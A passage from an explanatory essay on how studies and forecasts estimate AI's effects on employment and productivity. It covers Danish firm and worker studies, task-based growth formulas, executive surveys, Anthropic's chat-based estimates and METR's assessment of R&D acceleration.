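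Dates that firms didn't choose would be better still. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* uses the dates when firms' GitHub contracts came up for review. These schedules predate Copilot, so a review date should be unrelated to whether the firm had just had a good year. Comparing firms with earlier and later reviews gives a complier effect, meaning the effect on firms whose adoption depended on their review date.

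Past growth is one problem. Another is that a firm's wider strategy probably drives both its AI use and its hiring, and records of earlier employment would not show that strategy. The researchers therefore don't claim that AI caused the gap.

The choice of comparison firms could also bias the estimate the other way. The study counts firms as non-adopters only if they had still not adopted AI later. If growing firms were more likely to start using AI in 2024 or 2025, excluding them makes the comparison group grow more slowly, and the true gap is larger than 11%.

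AI seems likely to have had some effect on hiring at small Danish firms, judging mainly by the pattern across occupations. The 11% is better read as the size of a slowdown that coincided with adoption than as the size of AI's effect.

### From headcount to productivity

Having fewer employees raises a firm's labour productivity only if output falls by a smaller percentage. If small adopters had 15% fewer staff but the same sales they would otherwise have had, their sales per employee would be about 18% higher. If sales also fell by 15%, productivity would not have changed. The monthly wage records don't include sales, and the annual accounts, which ended in 2024 in the June version, are too noisy to distinguish between these cases. About half of the adopters said in the survey that AI had not yet been profitable, which is hard to reconcile with an 18% gain.

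Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that the central bank has so far found no clear effect on total employment. Signe Krogstrup, one of its governors, took this to mean that people who might have joined adopting firms had found work elsewhere. If they went to firms in the comparison group, the measured gap overstates the loss at adopters, but small adopters employ too few people for this to matter much.

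Industries more exposed to AI lost employment. Bonin and colleagues calculate that only about a quarter of this pattern came through adoption. The rest arose because these industries contain more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. A study that attributed the whole difference between industries to adoption would overstate its role about fourfold.

### Workers and workplaces that encourage chatbots

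A second Danish project used the same wage register and found almost no change. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, teachers, software developers and office clerks. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to pay and hours up to December of that year. The paper first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025).

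Workers who used chatbots earned about 9% more if their employer encouraged it and 4% more if it did not, compared with similar workers who neither used chatbots nor had an employer that encouraged it. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Relative to each worker's own earnings at that date, the effect of chatbots was close to zero, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The effect was close to zero even for workers who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

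Selection also complicated earlier research on computers and pay. In 1993 Alan Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned considerably more than those who didn't. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke then showed that German workers who used pencils had a similar wage advantage, which the pencils were unlikely to have caused.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, about 43% of the total, with the rest. More productive firms were more likely to encourage chatbots, but selection on recorded traits was mild, with firm characteristics explaining only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Total hours changed similarly at the two kinds of workplace, to within 2%, as did young workers' share of employment, to within a third of a percentage point. Even if every workplace that encouraged chatbots had suffered the largest loss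 in that share that fits the data, this would explain about 0.14 points of the 0.6-point fall in the occupations studied.

However, chatbot use in the two kinds of workplace differed by only 35 percentage points. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used them at work, compared with 76% where employers only encouraged their use. If each additional user saved 4% of their working time and employers turned all of it into fewer hours, total hours would fall by 35% of 4%, or 1.4%, which is too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

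Chatbot users changed occupation more often. By December 2024, they worked more hours in their latest occupation than non-users did, by about 4% of a full-time job. The two groups' trends had not differed in this way before ChatGPT. Users who switched saw their earnings grow 12 points faster than those of other employed workers. But people usually change occupation to earn more, so switchers who don't use chatbots would be a fairer comparison. The survey also came after many of the moves, so a new job may have led people to try a chatbot.

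### Two Danish answers

The central bank found employment 6% below its expected path after two years, while Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out changes in hours larger than 2% over about the same period. The results differ partly because the studies cover different groups. The central bank studied firms in most industries that reported using AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard studied workplaces with staff in 11 occupations, where the comparison group also used chatbots.

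The baseline may matter as much. In the invented example, adopters and non-adopters grew equally fast after January 2023, so comparing each group with its own level in that month would show no effect. The comparison with the extended path shows a loss of 7% after two years. Which comparison is right depends on whether adopters would have kept up their earlier pace without AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard allow adopters to have their own trend in their pooled estimates, but they fit it to the whole period, including the years after ChatGPT. As they acknowledge, the trend can therefore absorb part of an effect that builds up slowly. Anyone with access to the wage register could apply both baselines to the same firms and estimate effects separately for those with fewer than 100 staff.

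Neither project measures output. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they rely on what workers said about the benefits. Workers estimated that chatbots had raised their own earnings by between 0% and 0.5%, about a tenth of the time savings they reported, which implies that they saved a few percent of their working time. The developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI saved them time. If the Danish workers were right, firms kept most of the saved time, since 85% of users said they spent it on other tasks. Pay and hours would then not change, and any gain would have to appear in sales or in the quality of the work.

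## How forecasts use these estimates

Neither Danish project could measure what firms produced, and no study discussed so far covers a whole economy. To forecast how much AI will add to national output over a decade, forecasters therefore combine estimates like these with assumptions about how much of the economy they apply to. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report that published forecasts of the extra productivity from AI range from 0.1% to 2.5% a year. The lowest would barely show up in national statistics, while the highest would more than double recent American growth in output per hour.

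### Tasks affected times cost saved

Most of these forecasts start from one multiplication:

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Forecasts can use a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule for adding up efficiency gains across an economy. Suppose answering customers' questions makes up 5% of all production costs, and AI cuts the cost of answering them by 20%. The economy can then produce the same things with 1% fewer inputs, or 1% more with the same inputs. The rule assumes that prices reflect costs and that the people whose time AI saves go on to do work of similar value.

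Hulten's rule also works best for small changes. In the earlier illustration of code and review, a 180% rise in code raised finished software by only 24%, because reviewers could not keep up. Hulten's rule would give 67%, because it keeps code's share of the value at one half even though code is worth less as it piles up awaiting review.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known forecast of this kind. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, found that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which is under 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, took the same formula, kept one of the four inputs and changed the other three:

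| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could speed up | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed work | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.70% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

(Acemoglu's rounded inputs give 0.70%, slightly above the published 0.66%.)

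Only the 27% comes from the kind of evidence that earlier sections examined. It averages the 14% gain in the 2023 version of the support-centre study and a 40% saving in an experiment by Noy and Zhang, who let a random half of a group of professionals use ChatGPT for writing tasks. The average mixes extra output per hour (14%) with time saved (40%). Agents who solve 14% more problems per hour need about 12% less time for each, so the mismatch has little effect here, but it matters more when the savings are large.

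The other inputs rest on judgement or indirect evidence. Eloundou and colleagues judged which tasks a language model could make much faster. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that for 23% of the visual tasks they studied, computer vision would be cheaper than paying people. Acemoglu applied that share to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming.

### The same formula, ten times the growth

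Aghion and Bunel's figure is almost ten times Acemoglu's. Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes:

| What changes from Acemoglu's inputs | Gain per year, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 |
| Labour cost saving, from 27% to 40% | 0.10 |
| Share of tasks where AI pays, from 23% to 50% | 0.15 |
| Share of tasks AI could speed up, from 19.9% to 60% | 0.21 |
| All three | 0.68 |

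The labour saving accounts for only about a sixth of the difference between the two forecasts on a log scale. The rest comes from how many tasks the researchers think AI will reach.

Aghion and Bunel took the 60% from Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks and got a much higher share. Aghion and Bunel assume that this share of tasks is similar to the share of output. The 50% comes from projecting Svanberg and colleagues' calculation ten years ahead, with computing costs falling by 22% a year. If costs halved every year, about 80% of the tasks would be cost-effective to automate. For the labour saving, they averaged three studies, including a programming experiment with a 56% gain that Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. They used a 25% gain for the support centre, roughly the level its agents reached after a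 few months.

If Acemoglu had mistakenly used the support centre's raw gap of 41%, which is a badly identified estimate, the average saving would have been about 40% and the forecast 0.11 points a year instead of 0.07. That error is proportionally large, but smaller than the effect of switching to another exposure measure. Choosing which good studies to include matters about as much as the error would have. Averaging in METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers took 19% longer with AI, would cut the forecast to 0.03.

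Acemoglu's productivity forecast would not rise much even if AI tools were perfect. His inputs imply that AI profitably affects 4.6% of the economy's tasks. If AI did all of that work at no cost, productivity would rise by 2.6% in ten years, or 0.26 points a year. A much higher forecast would require AI to spread to many more tasks, and a trial of one tool on one task provides little evidence about whether it will.

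Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because early studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on work that depends on context, and allowing for this brings the forecast below 0.53%. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), from the OECD, starts from the same method and reaches 0.3 to 0.9 points a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also multiplies the share of activity affected by the cost saving, but counts a job as exposed only if AI could automate at least half of its activities. A job at 45% is left out while one at 55% counts in full, so the forecast depends on which side of that line jobs fall on.

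Forecasts also change as people repeat them. Cette and colleagues attribute 1.5% a year to Aghion and Bunel, whose central estimate from this formula is 0.68 points, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. Some forecasts are for total factor productivity and others for labour productivity, which rises by more because firms add equipment as they become more efficient. With a labour share of 0.57, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points correspond to about 1.2 points of labour productivity.

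### From adopting firms to the economy

The other method is for forecasters to multiply the estimated effect on a firm that adopts AI by the share of national output that adopters produce. Because the effect is on the firm's output, the result already accounts for delays while work waits for review and for time that workers save but don't use. But the selection problems and rivalry between firms can distort it more.

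Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year, of which firms that have adopted AI produce 400. A study finds that AI raised these firms' output by 4%, the size of the European estimate. The national gain is then 0.4 × 4%, or 1.6%. The table shows how this result changes when the 4% is wrong or the forecaster misuses it.

| What is really going on | Forecast | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| AI caused the whole 4%, all of it new output | 1.6% | 1.6% |
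| Adopters would have been 3 points ahead without AI | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Adoption doubles to 80% of output, but later adopters gain only 1% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Adopters took half of their extra sales from other firms | 2.1% | 0.8% |

Selection bias, in the second row, passes straight through to the forecast, whichever way it runs.

The 4% in the third row is correct for the firms it was estimated from, but the forecast wrongly assumes that all other firms will gain as much. This is selection on gains, and it makes the forecast too high because later adopters gain less. If they gained more, the forecast would be too low.

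In the last row, the adopters' sales rise by 16, of which 8 come from customers who left other firms. Those firms' sales fall 1.3%, from 600 to 592. Difference-in-differences compares a 4% rise with a 1.3% fall and gives an effect of 5.3%, which becomes 2.1% when multiplied by 0.4. But the economy has grown by only 8, or 0.8%. The distortion is smaller if AI also makes the market bigger, as it may have done for the online sellers. Forecasts built from the cost of tasks avoid the problem because saving an hour on a task doesn't take an hour from a competitor.

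Even if the estimated effect is correct, a forecast can multiply it by the wrong adoption share. Census figures for late 2025 show that American firms using AI in at least one business function make up 18% of firms and 32% of employment, while 69% of firms in the four-country executive survey use AI. Multiplying a 4% effect by these shares gives 0.7%, 1.3% and 2.8%. The forecast should use adopters' share of output, and define adoption the same way as the study that produced the effect. An estimate for listed companies that installed machine-learning software is not evidence of the effect on a restaurant that uses a chatbot to write its menu.

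These percentages are also one-time gains in the level of output. If the 1.6% gain is spread evenly over ten years, annual growth is 0.16 percentage points higher during those years and then returns to its old rate.

### What a clean estimate leaves out

Even if the support-centre estimate were exactly right for that centre, or a lottery had settled the effect on online shops beyond doubt, a forecast built on either result would still contain several errors.

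The people and firms in a study may differ from the rest of the economy. Researchers have mostly studied support chats, code and short pieces of writing, where AI does well and output is easy to count. If forecasters apply the gains from these tasks to nursing or construction, the forecast will be too high. Counting only the studied occupations would make it too low.

Older estimates are too low because AI tools have since improved. The support centre used GPT-3, and the other two experiments in Aghion and Bunel's average used tools from 2022 and early 2023. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of what AI models can do and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by models that reason step by step before they answer. A stronger model can raise three of the formula's inputs, because it can do more tasks, do some of them more cheaply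 and save more time on each. Nobody has a reliable way to convert a benchmark score into hours saved, so forecasters know the direction of this error better than its size.

Reorganisation takes longer than most studies last. Aghion and Bunel describe how factories first used electricity to turn the central shaft that already drove all their machines, which raised productivity little. From the 1910s each machine could have its own motor, so owners could arrange machines in the order the work required, and the assembly line followed. The change took about thirty years. A trial of a few weeks will miss gains like these, so a ten-year forecast based on it is probably too low. A forecast for the next two or three years could instead be too high, because firms may first lose output while they reorganise, as the American manufacturers seem to have done.

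Comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot show how prices and wages change when everyone adopts. The formula values an hour saved at the current wage. If AI frees a million support agents at about the same time, many will end up in work that pays less, and the national gain will be smaller than the formula's estimate. Estimates based on sales have another problem. A firm that can write software more cheaply earns more while its rivals still have the old costs, but once they catch up, competition lowers the price and the extra revenue goes to customers, though the economy still has the extra software. The combined effect could be positive or negative.

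Difference-in-differences also leaves out any gain that reaches both groups, such as cheaper parts from suppliers that use AI.

The formula covers the production of goods and services but not AI's help in finding new ideas, so Aghion and Bunel say their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound. Automating existing work raises growth only until the automation is complete, whereas faster research could raise it permanently. They also say growth could be lower than estimated if the few large companies that control much of the data and computing power behind AI keep out the new firms that would spread its benefits.

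### Forecasts without a causal estimate

Some forecasters do not use the causal estimates. Aghion and Bunel's other method assumes that AI will raise productivity growth about as much as an earlier wave of technology did. European labour productivity grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% a year from 1921 to 1932, when electricity was spreading through factories, which is 1.3 points more. In the United States, growth went from 1.4% to 2.2% in the years of the personal computer and the internet, a rise of 0.8 points. They conclude that AI should add between 0.8 and 1.3 points to annual productivity growth.

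These are before-and-after comparisons with no comparison group, and the 1920s differed from the years before the war in many other ways. The choice of examples also introduces selection, because historians remember electricity and computers as great technological waves partly because productivity rose when they spread. The average productivity gain across all the inventions that people once expected to transform the economy would be lower.

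#### What executives expect

Forecasters can ask executives directly, because executives know their own firms and can take account of newer tools, reorganisation and competitors. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, about nine in ten of whom had seen no effect so far on employment or productivity. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, with output up 0.8% and employment down 0.7%, so roughly half of the expected gain comes from having fewer staff. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. A separate sample of American employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

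Yotzov and colleagues aggregate these answers into a forecast of 1.4% over three years, or about half a point a year. Adding up firms' expectations could distort the total, because executives may expect AI to help them win customers from other firms, which not every firm can do. But the expected rise in output is too small for the distortion to be large.

American finance chiefs report larger gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 of them around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026). On average, the finance chiefs said that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. Their answers about how much AI had changed revenue and employment imply smaller gains, of about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services and 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services.

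So the same executives gave two answers, one more than twice the other. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap to delay, since better work may take time to bring in revenue. This is possible, and the executives do expect the implied gains to roughly double in 2026. But finance chiefs may also overrate AI, as the developers in METR's first trial did. The lower figures are closer to the American answers in the other survey, which come to about 0.75% a year.

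Baslandze and colleagues defend their survey by showing that finance chiefs predict their own firms' sales growth and prices well a year ahead. That is reassuring about sales, but it doesn't show that finance chiefs can tell how much of the growth came from AI, since they have to imagine how their firms would have done without it. The same team's summary in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow, which would be enough to explain small gains so far.

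#### What chat records imply

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses records of use instead of trials. Anthropic sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with it. By Claude's estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI saved 80% of that time. Anthropic then matched the conversations to an official US list of occupational tasks, weighted each task by its share of the national wage bill, and spread the gain over ten years. It estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth.

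*AI Economics* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and Anthropic use the same accounting framework. Their results differ partly because Anthropic uses much larger time savings. An 80% saving makes a person five times as fast, and Anthropic enters this in the formula as the logarithm of five, 1.61. A 27% saving enters as 0.31. A total gain of about 0.18 over ten years therefore implies that roughly 11% of the wage bill would get the full 80% saving. With a 27% saving on the same work, labour productivity would grow by about 0.35 points a year instead of 1.8.

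People tend to bring Claude the tasks where they expect it to help, but Anthropic applies the time saved in those conversations to every instance of the task in the economy. Suppose analysts write 100 reports a month and use Claude for the 20 that suit it best, saving 80% of the time on each. If Claude would save only 20% on the other 80, the average saving is 32%. In the logarithms that the formula uses, the average gain is 0.50 instead of 1.61, so the forecast for this task would be about three times too high. This is selection on gains among tasks instead of firms. It occurred in METR's second trial, where many developers held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI.

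Other errors bias the estimate in both directions. The records don't show the time users spend checking or correcting an answer after they leave the chat, so the estimated savings are too large. Some conversations may also produce things that nobody would have spent 90 minutes on without AI. In the other direction, Anthropic assigned no gain to tasks missing from the sample and assumed that models would not improve for ten years. It also assumed that the whole economy would be using such tools by then.

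Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, even though Claude saw only each task's title and description. This supports using Claude to rank tasks by length. The test didn't cover Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with AI, and Claude tended to overestimate short tasks, which would inflate the estimated savings on them. According to *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a guide by a firm that sells AI services, Anthropic later lowered its estimate from 1.8 points to about 1.0 to allow for tasks that Claude doesn't complete reliably.

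Anthropic lists the savings found in earlier experiments, which range from 56% down to a negative figure. It suggests that they may be smaller than its own estimates because the tools were older or because the experiments counted the work of refining the output. Selection is at least as likely a reason, because researchers chose the tasks in those experiments.

### One company's faster progress

If AI speeds up research, forecasts that leave out new ideas are too low. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, an AI developer. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from the evaluator METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast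 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index combining many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. With models from all developers included, the acceleration was 1.4 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

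METR has no comparison group, so it compares Anthropic with its own past. The figure for all developers doesn't provide a comparison group either, because the other laboratories also use AI in their research. The 80% is a judgement, based on interviews and internal records, about what would have happened without AI. If it is right and the pace has doubled, the pace without further help from AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI raised it by about two-thirds. If the pace is instead 1.4 times the old one, the same 80% implies that AI raised it by about 30%. Both calculations cover only AI's additional contribution, because Anthropic's staff already used Claude during the earlier period.

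Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

In this model, doubling research labour with AI makes progress 1.46 times as fast. Doubling computing power as well doubles the pace. Tadepalli counts the extra computing power separately and puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train the models as a cause, but that is separate from the computing power used for experiments.

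The disagreement is partly about what Anthropic would have done without AI. If it bought the extra computing because AI had made its researchers faster, the whole acceleration is in that sense due to AI. Tadepalli's split is more useful to a forecaster, because a drug company that gives its scientists the same AI tools, but no more laboratories to test their ideas in, should not expect its research to double in speed.

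Anthropic is also not a typical firm. Its employees are among the most experienced AI users anywhere, and much of their work is code that a computer can test in minutes. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see. Benchmarks with clear answers may also exaggerate progress on messier work, although scores on some are close to the maximum, which hides progress. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

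The assessment is more useful as a guide to how fast other estimates go out of date. A productivity trial that ended in October 2024 was 25 months old by November 2026. If progress doubled in speed after the first 12 months, the tools improved as much in that time as they would have in 38 months at the old pace. With the lower speed-up of 1.4 times, the equivalent is 30 months. A forecaster who allows for better models by extending the 2024 trend would miss much of that improvement.

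### What national data can show so far

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, compare this work with American data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. From analysis done mostly in June 2026, they conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth seems small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this largely to other causes because most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread. Baslandze and colleagues consider AI's role unclear, though they report that some economists credit it with part of the faster growth in 2024 and 2025.

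The argument from timing is the same check researchers make when they look at a firm's trends before it adopts AI. It shows that something else started the pickup, but not that the pickup would have lasted without AI, since a temporary improvement might have faded just as gains from AI began. Researchers also have no otherwise identical economy without AI to use as a comparison.

Small effects so far are compatible with most of the forecasts. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to detect, and the larger forecasts spread gains over ten years with no date for when those gains begin. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and they expect large, lasting effects on productivity eventually.

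How long national figures would take to separate the forecasts depends on how much productivity growth varies from year to year. Suppose its standard deviation is 1.2 points, a figure chosen for illustration, and researchers know its average without AI. By the standard used earlier for trials, they need an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting an extra 1.8 points a year, Anthropic's original estimate, would take about four years of data. Detecting half a point, roughly what the executives expect, would take 45 years. National data could therefore show fairly soon that a very high forecast is wrong, but they can't distinguish a modest one from zero within the ten years it covers.

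National productivity figures also include effects that don't come from firms adopting AI. Carollo and colleagues document a surge of investment in data centres and their chips, and AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Both can raise measured output per hour even if the firms that buy AI gain nothing from it. If national productivity accelerates over the next few years, economists will have to separate the gains from building AI from the gains from using it before they can say which forecast was right.
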